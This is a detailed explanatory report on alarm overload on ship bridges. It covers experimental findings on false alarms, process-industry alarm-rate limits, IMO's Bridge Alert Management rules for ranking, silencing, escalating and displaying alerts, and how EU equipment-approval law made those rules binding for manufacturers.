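Experiments partly support the idea that false alarms change behaviour. In a 1995 experiment that Schliemann-Haug cites from a literature review for HSE, people worked on a decision-making task while the researchers varied the probability that an alarm was false. As that probability rose, participants waited longer before they began troubleshooting and put less mental effort into it. Under increasing time pressure, they asked for more information to confirm the alarm instead of choosing the action with the best expected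 outcome. A ship's officer who does this uses up response time when there is least of it.

In Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, participants had to pick out target alarms from a stream of others. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the stream, and an alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The share of targets did not affect how well people detected them, but the speed of the stream did. This suggests that people can find the important alarms even when most are irrelevant, provided they have time to look.

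The two results are compatible because Stanton measured whether people could find an alarm they were looking for, while the 1995 experiment measured how readily they acted on one they doubted. Stanton's experiment also could not show what happens when most alarms are worth attention, since even its most favourable condition had nine irrelevant alarms for every target. Stanton concluded that designers should define and present alarms better, and was sceptical of filters that block alarms after they have gone off, because these can deprive operators of information.

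The recent evidence from ships is observational. In the cruise-ship departure that Lloyd's Register describes, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 observed alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. This shows how routine it had become to dismiss alarms on that ship, but the watchkeeper may have been right about all 34, so it isn't evidence that anyone dismissed a real danger.

Experience probably gives people some protection. Engineers who knew their ship well told Schliemann-Haug that they mentally filtered out unimportant alarms because they understood how the machinery fitted together. They still had to attend to each alarm briefly, so the filtering reduced their distrust but did not remove the interruption. Rather than rely on crews' experience, European aviation regulators require designers of large aeroplanes to minimise false and nuisance alerts, partly because a crew that has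 had too many may ignore a real one.

### How many alarms are too many?

Process plants have had numerical limits for decades. EEMUA first published its guide in 1999, and IEC 62682 followed in 2014. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, a group within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, compares the two. By its reasoning, an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, take action and see the plant recover before being ready for the next, which allows about six alarms an hour. The ten minutes is much longer than 40 seconds because it covers the whole response, including the wait for the plant to recover.

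| Measure for one operator | IEC 62682 (2014) |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, very likely acceptable | about 6 an hour |
| Long-run average, maximum manageable | about 12 an hour |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | about 1% |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | about 1% |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 |
| Time in alarm flood | about 1% |

EEMUA 191 has the same steady-state target of one alarm in ten minutes. Sources differ on its limit for emergencies. The IChemE Safety Centre gives 20 alarms in ten minutes, while the website Human Factors 101 gives fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

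IEC 62682 sets the flood threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It counts the flood as continuing until a ten-minute period has fewer than five, so that a brief lull does not end it. Seven alarms in ten minutes would therefore continue an existing flood but not start one. Under this definition, exactly ten alarms in every ten-minute period would never count as a flood, although 60 an hour is five times the maximum manageable average.

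Lloyd's Register has used two hourly figures that seem to conflict. Its 2024 field study compared ships against a limit of 12 alarms an hour. Its follow-up, *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), used a benchmark of fewer than 30, and MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that fewer than half of the 11 ships met it. The two figures are most likely different measures from the same standard, with 12 as a long-run average and 30 as the mark of a bad hour, which should be very rare. This fits Lloyd's Register's statement that the follow-up applied the targets in IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. If 30 were meant as an average, it would be two and a half times the standard's maximum.

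A ship needs both measures. A ship that spends 22 hours at sea with two alarms an hour, then two hours entering port with 60 an hour, averages 6.8 an hour for the day, which is close to the ideal. But two of its 24 hours, about 8%, have more than 30 alarms, and those are the hours when the officers are busiest.

### Floods that an average conceals

Schliemann-Haug found 218 alarm floods in the engine-room log of a freight ferry more than 20 years old, even though the alarm system was in flood only 0.42% of the time, well within the 1% target. The longest flood lasted an hour, and the worst peaked at 282 alarms in ten minutes, or about one every two seconds. At 40 seconds each, those 282 alarms would have taken one person more than three hours to handle.

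Both figures can be true because the record is long. A flood lasts at least ten minutes by definition, so 218 of them take up at least 36 hours. For 36 hours to be only 0.42% of the total, the log must cover about a year. If most of the floods were short, the engineers had one roughly every 40 hours. The 1% target would allow even more, about ten ten-minute floods every week.

The standard's remedy is to report the number of floods and the size of the highest peaks alongside the average, and it recommends analysing different kinds of operation separately. For a ship, that would mean separate figures for the open sea, manoeuvring and cargo work, so that quiet days at sea could not offset an arrival with many alarms.

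### Why a bridge may need lower limits

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks suit process plants with central control rooms, and that other industries should adjust them. There, the operator's main job is to supervise the plant, and they can often respond to alarms from the desk. A bridge officer has to fit alarms around steering, traffic and the look-out. EEMUA 191 says that other duties often severely limit how much alarm work is acceptable.

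At the Rijeka average of 1.4 minutes per alarm, the process-plant maximum of 12 alarms an hour would take up roughly 17 minutes, or 28% of the officer's time. Maglić's suggested limit of a tenth of the watch would allow only about four alarms an hour. Officers could handle more if most alarms on their bridge needed only a glance, but each alarm would still interrupt what they were doing.

Schliemann-Haug also suspects that the process-plant limits are too optimistic for ships, partly because an engineer may have to leave the control room to deal with an alarm, but he considers them ambitious enough until someone develops maritime limits. None of the 11 ships whose engine-room logs he later analysed met the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. Their peaks ranged from 21 on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship.

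## How do the international rules rank, silence and display alerts?

Bridge alert management began as an attempt to give officers one consistent way to handle alerts from different manufacturers' equipment. The German transport ministry and the European Commission paid researchers to record alarms on six ships, on the voyages that Baldauf and colleagues also described. Motz, Hockel and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*, report that the findings went to the German-coordinated IMO group drafting the new rules. Most of the mariners they interviewed wanted a single alarm display, so they would no longer have to "run around the bridge" looking for the device that was sounding.

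IMO wrote its first alert rules of this kind in 2007, as part of its standard for integrated navigation systems, and left room to extend them to other bridge equipment. It did so in May 2010 with resolution MSC.302(87), *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management*. The resolution applies to every alert that appears on the bridge, including those from elsewhere on the ship, and overrides conflicting alert requirements in older performance standards. The resolution itself only makes recommendations to governments, but EU law later made testing against it compulsory for new equipment.

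### Four priorities

The rules give each of the four priorities its own criteria and presentation:

| Priority | Condition | First presentation | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship, needing immediate action | A distinctive signal | Set out in a separate code |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action | Continuing sound and flashing message | Needed |
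| Warning | Needs immediate attention but not yet action | One short sound and flashing message | Needed |
| Caution | Out of the ordinary and worth knowing about | Silent, steady message | Not needed |

The emergency alarms in IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators include the general alarm that sends everyone to assembly stations, the fire alarm, the main alarm for water in a cargo hold, and the alarms that sound when a fire-extinguishing system is about to discharge or a powered watertight door is closing.

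The Code also says that navigational alerts on the bridge should reach 75 to 85 decibels at a distance of one metre, or at least ten decibels above the background noise, but never more than 85. The cruise-ship captain who complained about his chart alarms had mistaken a minimum for a maximum, but alarms above 85 decibels were too loud either way.

IMO has defined "warning" inconsistently. Under the 2010 resolution, a warning needs immediate attention but no immediate action, but under the Code, which IMO adopted less than six months earlier, it needs neither. A manufacturer working from the Code could reasonably assign a flashing, audible warning to a condition that merits only a silent caution under the resolution.

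Manufacturers do much of the ranking. IMO expects them to apply its ranking criteria to any alerts they add to the required ones, and these additions made up most of the alarms in the 2008 counts. The criteria leave plenty of room for judgement, and a manufacturer worried about liability may well choose the higher priority.

### Where an officer can acknowledge an alert

The resolution also sorts alerts into three categories, according to where someone can deal with them.

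Category A alerts require the officer to look at a particular screen. For example, an officer cannot judge the danger of a collision from a line of text, so the officer has to go to the radar, or whichever station handles collision avoidance, and acknowledge the alarm there. The alarm sounds only at that station. For Category B alerts, a text message gives enough information, so the officer can acknowledge them at a central display. Category C alerts, such as certain engine alarms, cannot be acknowledged on the bridge, but the officer can see that they exist and whether an engineer has responded.

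Priority and category are independent of each other, as some examples from IMO's 2007 list show:

| Alert | Priority | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Another ship will pass too close, too soon | Alarm | A |
| The ship is about to cross its safety contour | Alarm | A |
| The ship has left its planned route | Alarm | A |
| The radar has lost track of a target | Warning | A |
| The satellite receiver has lost its position | Warning | B |
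| The satellites are badly placed for an accurate position | Caution | B |

The sound rule for category A would have helped the cruise-ship captain, whose route alarms came from 12 displays at once. The priorities do less to reduce the number of alerts. If the common "lost target" alerts were classed as warnings, each would make one short sound instead of a continuing one, but there would be just as many of them.

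### From the first sound to the history list

Suppose an autopilot that is following a planned track stops receiving the ship's speed. This is a category B alarm, and under the 2010 resolution it goes through these stages:

1. A sound starts and a message flashes, at the autopilot and on the central display if the ship has one.
2. The officer can silence the sound, but the message keeps flashing.
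3. If the officer has not acknowledged the alarm within 30 seconds, the sound starts again.
4. Once the officer acknowledges it, the sound stops and the message stays lit without flashing.
5. When the speed data return, the message moves from the list of active alerts to a history list, with the times at which the alarm began, the officer acknowledged it and the fault ended.

If the data return before the officer has acknowledged the alert, the sound stops by itself, but the message normally stays until someone acknowledges it. Collision alarm messages can disappear without acknowledgement once the other ship is no longer a danger.

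Silencing an alarm is easy because it does little harm. The sound returns after half a minute, which reminds an officer who silenced it to hear a helm order. This should keep silenced alarms from going unnoticed, as they can on some systems. Acknowledging an alarm stops the sound for as long as the fault continues.

A history list of this kind might have helped on Viking Sky, where the low-oil alarms disappeared from the screen once they cleared. A central system that follows BAM should be able to keep its history for at least 24 hours, long enough for engineers on the next watch to find such alarms if they check the list.

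A category C alarm must be acknowledged somewhere other than the bridge, such as the engine room. The bridge officer can silence it for a time, but the sound returns if nobody there has acknowledged it, so the officer keeps hearing the alarm when the engineers are slow to respond.

### Warnings that nobody answers

A warning makes only one short sound, so an officer who is talking on the radio could easily miss it. The message keeps flashing, and within five minutes the system must either repeat the warning or raise it to an alarm, which sounds until someone responds. Some equipment lets the officer set the delay, up to that limit, and some has its own requirements.

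In one of these special cases, an autopilot following a planned route gives a warning when it is about to change course. The warning becomes an alarm if nobody has acknowledged it by the time the ship reaches the turn, and the system then calls a back-up navigator. Escalation is useful here because an unacknowledged warning may mean that nobody has checked whether the turn is safe.

IMO's 2007 rules were stricter. An unanswered warning on an integrated navigation system became an alarm after 60 seconds unless the user had set another time. The 2010 resolution gives officers up to five minutes to respond and does not require an unanswered warning to become an alarm.

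Even the milder version would have been much more noticeable than the brief sound that the officers of Royal Majesty missed. Under BAM, the loss of position would be a category B warning. It would also sound at the central display, flash until an officer acknowledged it, repeat within five minutes if nobody did, and stay on the list until the receiver worked again. An officer could still acknowledge the warning and then forget it.

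### The central display

Central alert management (CAM) collects alerts and shows them in one place. It is optional, though IMO set requirements for the central displays that owners choose to install. All the equipment on a bridge can therefore follow BAM, and the officer may still have to walk from one device to another. An integrated navigation system includes a central display.

The display must show at least 20 recent alerts at once, with the highest priority first. Alerts of equal priority appear in the order they occurred. If there are more alerts than fit on the screen, the display must make this obvious, and one key press brings up the rest. Another key press returns the officer to the most urgent alerts. New alerts must remain visible while the officer views a different page, such as the history list.

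One key press temporarily silences all alerts, but the officer has to acknowledge alarms and warnings individually. The list also includes Category A alerts, and the display should make clear that the officer must acknowledge them elsewhere. Each message should, as far as practicable, help the officer decide what to do, and an explanation should be available on request. IMO expects an officer new to the ship to learn all this in about 30 minutes from the manufacturer's material.

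The display can also combine alerts of the same kind and priority into one line, which IMO calls aggregation. Twelve dangerous ships on the radar can appear as a single collision entry, with the details shown on the radar. The officer can silence a combined alert but not normally acknowledge it, because that would dismiss all twelve dangers at once. Each new alert in the group triggers the combined alert again, so aggregation keeps the list short but does not make a busy bridge much quieter.

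### If the central system fails

If one display handles every alert, its failure could cause all of them to be lost. IMO gives designers two ways to prevent this. The connected devices can go back to presenting their own alerts, or, if they have handed that function to the central system, a back-up must be able to take over safely. The back-up's power supply must survive any single failure. If one workstation fails, at least one other must be able to show the central list.

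The central system draws power from both the main and the emergency supply, switches between them automatically, and restarts by itself after a blackout. Its manufacturer also has to analyse possible failures and show that none would stop the connected devices from raising alerts.

The central system may also lose contact with a single device. The display then gives a warning about the lost connection and removes that device's alerts from the active list, because the system cannot check whether they still apply. The alerts return when the connection is restored. Until then the list is shorter than it should be, and the officer has to understand that the warning means checking the device itself. On Stena Scandica, where the instruments failed one after another, such a display might have shown a series of these warnings. The officers would then have known which devices had lost connection,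 but not that the emergency switchboard had lost power.

### Calling another officer

If nobody answers an alarm, the bridge watch alarm can call someone else. Its main purpose is to detect an officer who can no longer keep watch, for example because of illness or an attack on the ship. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) allows a quiet period of 3 to 12 minutes, which only the master can change. The officer has to reset the system before the period ends, either with a button or by using other equipment that can register an alert person at work. Holding the button down does not extend the period, and the buttons may only be in places with a proper look-out. With the longest setting, an officer who collapses just after a reset sets off this sequence:

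| Time since the last reset | Response |
|---|---|
| 12 min | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 12 min 15 s | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 min 30 s | An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is |
| 14 min | An alarm sounds where other capable crew members are |

On a large ship, the last delay can be three minutes instead of 90 seconds, to give the master or back-up officer time to reach the bridge.

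This sequence would not help an officer who is awake but overwhelmed and keeps resetting the system while alarms accumulate. IMO's 2007 rules cover that case by having an integrated navigation system pass an alarm to the watch alarm if nobody acknowledges it within a time that the user sets. The original alarm continues to sound and flash on the bridge. A short delay brings help sooner, but it may also encourage officers to avoid waking the master by acknowledging alarms without reading them.

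The 2010 resolution does not include this transfer and mentions the watch alarm only in its instructions for installation manuals. IEC kept the transfer in its 2021 test standard for integrated navigation systems, even though the resolution had by then replaced most of the 2007 alert rules. A ship without an integrated navigation system may have the transfer only where the rules for a particular device require it, as they do for track-following autopilots.

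The rules for the watch alarm are changing. The 2002 standard included an automatic mode that ran the watch alarm only while the autopilot was on. Lloyd's Register reports that IMO later advised ships not to use this mode because it was incompatible with SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. SOLAS requires the watch alarm to run whenever a ship is under way at sea. In April 2026 IEC circulated a draft test standard that aligns the watch alarm with BAM and includes a section on the transfer of alarms. The draft also stops using the term "alarms" for the watch alarm's own sounds, since they are calls for a person and do not appear on the list of active alerts. The Code on Alerts and Indicators still classifies the calls to the master and crew as alarms.

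### What the IEC standards add

The IMO resolution describes what an officer should see and hear, but manufacturers also need to know exactly what one device should send to another. IEC 62923, published in two parts in 2018, supplies this detail. The first part turns the resolution into requirements and tests, and the second assigns standard numbers to alerts.

Every alarm or warning is always in one of a fixed set of states. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency lists them in *Bridge alert management* (2023), a recommendation it adopted from the EU:

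| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active, unacknowledged | The condition exists and nobody has responded |
| Active, silenced | Someone has stopped the sound for a time |
| Active, acknowledged | Someone has confirmed seeing it, but the condition continues |
| Active, responsibility transferred | Another system has taken over presenting it |
| Rectified, unacknowledged | The condition has ended but nobody has responded |
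| Normal | There is nothing to report |

A caution is either active or normal. Devices exchange five kinds of message: a report of an alert, a list of active alerts repeated at intervals, a command such as "acknowledge", a refusal of a command, and a confirmation that the connection still works. A radar can therefore refuse an attempt to acknowledge its collision alarm from the central display, and a central system can tell a quiet device from a disconnected one.

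The agency asks testers to try acknowledging a category A alarm remotely and to check that a silenced alarm sounds again after 30 seconds. Pressing the silence button repeatedly must not turn the reminder off permanently, although the officer may silence it again each time it returns.

"Responsibility transferred" is the state that can reduce the number of alerts. It lets a system with more information take over an alert from the device that raised it and assess how urgent the problem is. The system has to identify the alert to do this, but manufacturers may word the same alert differently. The IEC therefore lists a standard number for each alert that the IMO or the IEC's own standards require, so that a computer can recognise it whatever the brand. Manufacturers number their other alerts from 10,000 upwards. One company's navigation system may be unable to interpret another company's alert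 10,047, in which case it can display the alert but can hardly assess its urgency.

In 2022, IEC added a guideline, PAS 62923-101, for people who write equipment standards or design alerts. Its main distinction is between symptomatic and functional alerts. A symptomatic alert reports a technical fault, such as a broken antenna connection, and the officer has to work out what it means for the ship. A functional alert reports the consequence, for example that the ship has no reliable position, and if possible includes advice on what to do. Where several faults have the same consequence and call for the same response, one functional alert should replace the separate alerts, in keeping with IMO's rule that one situation should produce only one alert if practicable. The technical details needed for repairs belong on a separate maintenance screen.

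According to the guideline, BAM is a set of requirements for every device that raises alerts, so an owner cannot add it by buying one unit and connecting old equipment to it. In 2022, most IMO equipment standards and many IEC standards still used older ideas about alarms. An IMO paper found that neither of two common receivers for maritime safety broadcasts, NAVTEX and SafetyNET, was fully compatible with the 2010 resolution, and that only NAVTEX could report an alarm to other equipment. The guideline was provisional, and IEC had to replace or withdraw it by September 2026.

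### One broken cable

Suppose the antenna cable of a ship's main satellite receiver breaks, as it did on Royal Majesty. The chart, the radar and an autopilot following a planned track all use that receiver's position. If each device reports its own difficulty, the officer gets these alerts, with the priorities from IMO's 2007 list:

| Device | Alert | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Loss of position | Warning |
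| ECDIS | Positioning system failure | Warning |
| Radar | Failure of a sensor in use | Warning |
| Autopilot | Position sensor failure | Alarm |

With two charts and two radars, there could be six alerts. On an older bridge they might all sound alike. The officer would have to go to each device to silence it, work out that one fault caused all the alerts, and then connect each device to the second receiver, even though the autopilot needs attention first.

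On a bridge with BAM, an integrated navigation system and a working second receiver, the same fault should take a different course:

1. The main receiver reports the loss of position to the navigation system, using the standard number for that alert.
2. The navigation system recognises the number and checks whether the second receiver has a valid position.
3. It supplies the second receiver's position to the chart, the radar and the autopilot, which therefore have no failure to report.
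4. It takes responsibility for the main receiver's alert, so the receiver itself does not go on sounding.
5. It shows the officer one message about the effect on navigation.

The priority of that message depends on what equipment is left. Motz and colleagues give the example of a ship with three position sensors, where losing one may need only a caution because the other two still provide a reliable position. A ship that loses one of two receivers still has a position, but it can no longer compare receivers to see if one is wrong. The 2007 list ranks the loss of such a check as a warning, so unless the system can verify the position in another way, the officer should hear one short sound and acknowledge one message.

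If the second receiver also fails, the officer has to act, so the message should become an alarm. The alarm should report that the ship has lost its position and that the autopilot can no longer follow the track. The two receiver faults that caused this should not trigger separate audible alerts.

Much of the benefit comes from the integrated navigation system and the spare receiver. IMO wants systems to check an alert against other information "wherever possible" before they present it, but does not require every bridge to have equipment that can do this. Separate devices that all follow BAM could still produce four alerts for the broken cable. The alerts would have sensible priorities and distinct sounds, but the officer would have to work out that they had the same cause.

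A quieter response also carries a risk, as the unnoticed change to estimated positions on Royal Majesty showed. A caution is silent and needs no acknowledgement, so an officer could sail for hours without realising that the ship had lost one of its receivers. That is acceptable only if the system is right that the remaining receivers are reliable. If interference affected several receivers together, for example, and the system wrongly judged them reliable, it would hold back alerts that the officer needed.

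### The design in an alarm flood

Most of these rules work best when alerts arrive a few at a time. If 40 category B alarms arrive within a minute, the central display may have room for only half of them. Acknowledging them all would take 3 minutes 20 seconds at five seconds each, or nearly 27 minutes at 40 seconds each, which allows some thought about each alarm.

A button that acknowledged every alarm at once would let an officer dismiss 40 alarms in a second without reading them, and the one that mattered would stay silent until its cause went away. Having to acknowledge each alarm separately puts every message in front of the officer, but someone working through a long list may well press the key 40 times without reading any of them.

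The single silence button is a sensible compromise because it stops the noise immediately without clearing any messages. But the silence lasts only 30 seconds, so an officer who needs five minutes to get through a narrow channel may have to press the button ten times. A new alarm will end the silence sooner.

Escalation adds to the load at the same moment. An officer busy turning the ship may sensibly leave ten warnings for later. Within five minutes all ten will sound again, and those that have become alarms will continue to sound until somebody acknowledges or silences them. The equipment escalates the warnings as if the officer had missed them, when the officer may have seen them and decided that the turn was more important. Manufacturers can soften this by repeating warnings instead of raising them to alarms, though that gives less help to an officer who really has missed one.

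Designers could also hold back alerts that do not matter in the current situation. Under IMO's 2007 standard, an integrated navigation system should be able to reduce alerts this way, using information about the ship's equipment and circumstances. IEC's guideline discusses alerts that change with the ship's mode of operation, but leaves the choice of alerts to equipment standards and designers. Both documents encourage fewer alerts, but neither sets a limit on their number.

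The 2010 resolution sets no limit on alerts either. It aims, among other things, to spare the bridge team "redundant and superfluous" announcements, but the only number it gives for alerts is the minimum of 20 that a central display must be able to show. A bridge could meet every requirement and still have 74 alarms an hour, the peak observers recorded in the Strait of Gibraltar.

Leaving out a limit on alarm rates has a practical reason. A laboratory tests one product at a time, but the number of alarms on a bridge depends on the whole installation, the traffic, the waters and the alarm limits the crew has set, so no manufacturer could promise a rate for a ship it had not seen. Process plants measure alarm rates after the equipment is in use. A ship with a central display could do the same, because its history list already records when each alert began and when someone acknowledged it, but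 the resolution includes no provision for counting alerts.

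## How did the Marine Equipment Directive make the rules binding?

In the 2010 resolution, IMO only recommends that governments "encourage" bridge alert management on ships flying their flags and in equipment that presents alerts on or after 1 July 2014. Its recommendation on central displays is slightly firmer, saying that any an owner installs from that date should meet the standard.

SOLAS is binding and requires flag states to approve a ship's main navigation equipment against performance standards no lower than IMO's. The BAM resolution let each government decide whether to treat BAM as one of those standards, so a manufacturer might have needed BAM for one flag and not for another. The EU removed that choice for its members' ships by writing BAM into the conditions for approving equipment.

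### How a recommendation becomes a requirement

The Marine Equipment Directive (Directive 2014/90/EU) replaced a 1996 directive. According to the European Parliament, it covers equipment on EU ships if international rules require the flag state to approve that equipment, regardless of where the ship is when the equipment is installed. For example, a Greek-flagged ship being built in South Korea needs a compliant radar even if it never visits Europe.

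The Directive requires equipment to meet the international conventions, the IMO resolutions that give effect to them, and the relevant test standards, rather than setting alert rules of its own. The European Commission issues implementing regulations that list which resolutions and test standards apply to each item. These regulations bind manufacturers in every member state without any national legislation. The BAM resolution was only a recommendation to governments, but compliance with it became a condition of sale once the Commission listed it.

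A company that wants to sell a radar for EU ships goes through these steps:

1. It looks up radar in the annex to the current regulation, which gives the performance requirements and the test standards.
2. It submits the design to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess equipment. If the design passes, the body issues a type-examination certificate.
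3. A notified body also checks production, either by auditing the factory's quality system or by examining the finished products.
4. The company puts the wheel mark, a symbol of a ship's steering wheel, on each radar and issues a declaration of conformity.

For a one-off product, a notified body can assess the single unit instead.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/90/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the mark is followed by the number of the body that checked production and by the year. The manufacturer applies the mark, and the European Union treats it as the manufacturer's guarantee that the equipment complies. The Directive also sets extra conditions for national authorities when they issue or renew certificates for equipment on their ships, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Safer and less polluting equipment on EU ships*.

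The Commission has issued ten implementing regulations since 2017, about one a year, and a new one can override an existing approval. DNV's *New Bridge Alert Management (BAM) requirements are now in force* warns manufacturers that later changes may overrule the expiry date on a certificate. A radar could therefore have needed a new assessment when the BAM tests became compulsory, even if its certificate had years left to run.

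### Binding before there was a test

The first implementing regulation, 2017/306, entered into force on 16 March 2017. It required manufacturers to consider the BAM resolution, as applicable, for all navigation equipment, and cited it in the entries for most items. However, DNV GL's *Updated requirements to Bridge Alert Management (BAM) in the Marine Equipment Directive* (2017) noted that the regulation did not explain which parts of the resolution a product had to meet. IEC was still drafting the test standard.

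DNV GL therefore published its own interpretation and based its approvals on it. The interpretation drew on older standards for bridge displays, digital messages between devices and integrated navigation systems. Another notified body could have read the resolution differently and approved a product that DNV GL would have rejected, even though one aim of the directive is to have every EU country interpret international standards in the same way. An EU recommendation, NAV-017, later gave all notified bodies a common interpretation.

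IEC published its two BAM standards in 2018. The second implementing regulation, which the European Commission (2018) published that May, did not yet include them, but the third did. The European Commission's *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 108th Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) gives the dates that followed:

| Date | Step | Effect on manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
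| May 2010 | IMO adopts the resolution | None unless a flag state acts |
| July 2014 | Start date that IMO recommended | None unless a flag state acts |
| March 2017 | Regulation 2017/306 enters into force | BAM applies to EU ships, but without a standard test |
| 2018 | IEC publishes the two parts of IEC 62923 | A standard test exists |
| September 2019 | The Commission publishes Regulation 2019/1397 | The test applies to most navigation and radio equipment, with a transition period |
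| 29 August 2021 | Transition period ends | Last day to install untested equipment on an EU ship |

Manufacturers had about two years to update their products. The deadline came more than eleven years after IMO adopted the resolution and seven years after IMO's recommended start date. Few effects of BAM are likely to appear in accident reports or alarm logs before 2021, except for ships whose owners chose compliant equipment early.

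### The rules since August 2026

Regulation 2026/1434 has applied since 31 August 2026. Its entry for the gyro compass, which supplies the ship's heading to the radar and the autopilot, shows how BAM appears in the law. This is the newest row for that item in the Spanish edition, the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1434 de la Comisión* (2026):

| Column in the annex | Gyro compass (item MED/4.65) |
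|---|---|
| Performance requirements | SOLAS regulation V/19 and several IMO resolutions, including MSC.302(87), the BAM resolution |
| Test standards | IEC 62923-1:2018 and IEC 62923-2:2018 for BAM, ISO 8728:2024 for the compass itself, and others for displays, data connections and general durability |
| First date on the market | 31 August 2026 |
| Last date for installation | None yet |

Manufacturers can choose between a set of European standards and an equivalent international set. Both sets include the two BAM standards, so manufacturers cannot avoid them by choosing one set over the other.

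The compass entry changed in 2026, but its BAM requirements did not. The previous version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1533* (2025), listed the same two BAM standards with the 2014 edition of the compass standard. That regulation has two rows for radar, and both require BAM. The older row allows yards to install radars tested against earlier standards for data connections until 23 September 2028. DNV's *Updated Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1434 amending the MED* (2026) does not list radar among the items with new requirements, so the radar requirements probably carried over.

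DNV lists 25 items with new or updated requirements, 15 of them radio equipment, and no new kinds of equipment. Only three are navigation items: the gyro compass, the propeller revolution indicator and the system that steers a ship along a planned track. The Commission also merged the two entries for ordinary autopilots into one, and did the same for voyage data recorders, which store information for accident investigators. The year before brought far more changes to bridge equipment. DNV's *Updated Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1533 amending the MED* (2025) lists updates for radar, ECDIS, AIS, satellite receivers, integrated navigation systems and the bridge watch alarm.

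The Commission handled VHF radios in the opposite way from BAM. IMO had adopted a newer performance standard for these radios, but the Commission left it out of the certification requirements because no test standard existed, according to a note in the annex. The new row in the 2026 regulation includes the newer standard, alongside a test standard from 2025. Waiting avoided the confusion of 2017, but radios continued to be approved under the old standard for a few more years.

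### What a compliance test checks

The UK kept a similar system after leaving the EU. Its recommendation on testing, *Bridge alert management*, is the UK version of NAV-017 and shows how much of the testing consists of reading documents.

The manufacturer submits its manuals and a list of every alert the product can raise, with each alert's number, title, priority and category. The tester compares the list with IMO's criteria for ranking alerts and checks that the wording is simple and unambiguous. The tester then exchanges messages with the product, takes it through every priority, category and alert state it supports, and checks that an unanswered warning escalates within five minutes. Finally, the tester picks two alarms, two warnings and two cautions at random and checks that the product displays them correctly.

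A stand-alone ECDIS had 44 alarm messages in the 2008 counts. If a new one had 44 alerts, the tester would check how six of them are displayed, or about 14%. That is a reasonable sample if the same software displays every alert, and the tester has at least read the full list.

Testers have to judge whether each alert has the right priority, but not whether it should exist. A product with a hundred pointless cautions could pass if the manufacturer had ranked and described them properly. Manufacturers therefore keep almost complete control over how many alerts they add to the required ones.

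Some product standards, such as the 2013 one for radar, are older than the BAM tests. According to the UK recommendation, some of these standards specify an older set of alert messages, or none. Because the BAM resolution overrides them, a compliant product must support the newer messages.

The UK text is more lenient than EU law in one respect. It accepts a procedure from the 2012 test standard for integrated navigation systems as an alternative to part of the 2018 BAM test. The EU annex requires both parts of IEC 62923 and allows no such alternative, so a product that had passed only the older procedure would not qualify for an EU ship.

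### Are distress calls bridge alerts?

The rules did not make clear how BAM applied to radios. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, asked IMO whether the BAM resolution covered the alarm that sounds when a ship's radio receives a distress call, and IMO's members disagreed.

Some argued that BAM was for events on the officer's own ship, so it did not cover distress calls from other ships. Others replied that the definition of an alert contains no such limit, and that excluding distress calls would force officers to handle two kinds of alert differently. Several of IMO's radio standards refer to the BAM resolution without explaining how to apply it to distress calls. According to the European Commission, the problem arose because BAM and the Code on Alerts and Indicators were drafted without considering the procedures of the international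 distress system.

By then, EU law had for more than two years required most radio equipment to pass BAM tests, while IMO's members were still debating whether a radio's most important signal was a bridge alert. In January 2024 the Commission drafted a proposal for IMO to investigate the problem and, if possible, amend the standards. It warned that the uncertainty could delay new test standards for radios.

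The draft also shows how making BAM binding changed how Europe negotiates over it. The Commission considers the subject an exclusive EU responsibility because any change at IMO could alter the EU's own regulation. The 27 member states and the Commission were therefore to submit the proposal jointly, whereas each country might previously have argued its own case.

### Ships and equipment outside the rules

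The Directive covers EU-flagged ships wherever they sail, but not a Liberian-flagged ship, even one that only sails between Rotterdam and Hamburg. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area (EEA). On 28 August 2026, the EEA Joint Committee (2026) adopted the decision to bring the latest regulation into the EEA, three days before the regulation took effect in the EU.

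The Directive does not bind Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, which run three of the world's largest ship registers. IMO's recommendation is the common starting point for their ships, and any firm duty to install BAM equipment would have to come from national law, a classification society's rules or the owner's contract with the yard. Many of these ships probably carry compliant equipment, since a manufacturer that has redesigned its radar for the EU market has little reason to keep making the old version for other markets. This is a guess about how manufacturers behave, and it doesn't establish how many ships have such equipment.

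The central display remains optional even on EU ships, because the Directive governs how equipment is approved and does not add to the equipment SOLAS requires ships to carry.

Equipment that was already on board in August 2021 can stay there. For most navigation equipment, the relevant date is when it was first installed in working position on an EU ship. For some radios, the current rules use the date of delivery to the shipyard instead, if installation follows within 30 months. A ship delivered in early 2021 may keep its original radar and autopilot until they wear out. If the owner replaces only the radar in 2027, the new radar will follow BAM but the old autopilot will not, and the officer will have to know both ways of handling alerts.

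Only equipment that can raise alerts needs a BAM test, so the annex lists no BAM standards for pilot ladders, signalling lamps or radar reflectors. That exclusion is harmless. A more important limit is that the Commission attached the tests to navigation and radio equipment, although the resolution also covers engine alerts that reach the bridge. The system that generates those alerts can fall outside both groups and so not need a BAM test, even though its alerts add to the officer's load.

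Notified bodies approve products one at a time, so the Directive's tests do not measure how many alerts the finished bridge produces in an hour. IMO's resolution provides for documents from which a surveyor can learn how a central system is configured. These could help the surveyor find a wrongly connected device, but they do not show the total alert load either.

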